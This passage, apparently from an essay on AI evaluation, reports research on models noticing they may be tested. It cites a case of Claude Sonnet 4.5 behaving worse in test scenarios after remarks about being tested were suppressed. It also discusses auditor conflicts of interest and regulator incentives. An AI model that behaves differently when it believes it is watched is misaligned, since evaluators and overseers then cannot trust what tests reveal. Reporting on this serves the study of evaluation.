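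A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that, in very rare cases, models wrote that they might be in an evaluation. They treat this rate as a minimum, because a model can detect a test without mentioning it and they could see only part of most models' reasoning. They also cite an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved worse in some test scenarios after Anthropic suppressed such remarks.

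Evaluators have interests of their own, as Peppe did when he guaranteed deals between the butcher and the livestock seller. Suppose an auditor earns $1 million a year from a developer and expects to lose the contract if it reports a serious fault. That gives the auditor a reason to look less closely and the developer a reason to hire lenient auditors. Paying auditors from a common fund, or having someone other than the developer choose them, would make them less dependent on the developer. A public regulator would not depend on the developer's fees, but it might delay a safe model for months because the public would blame it for an accident but would hardly notice the delay.
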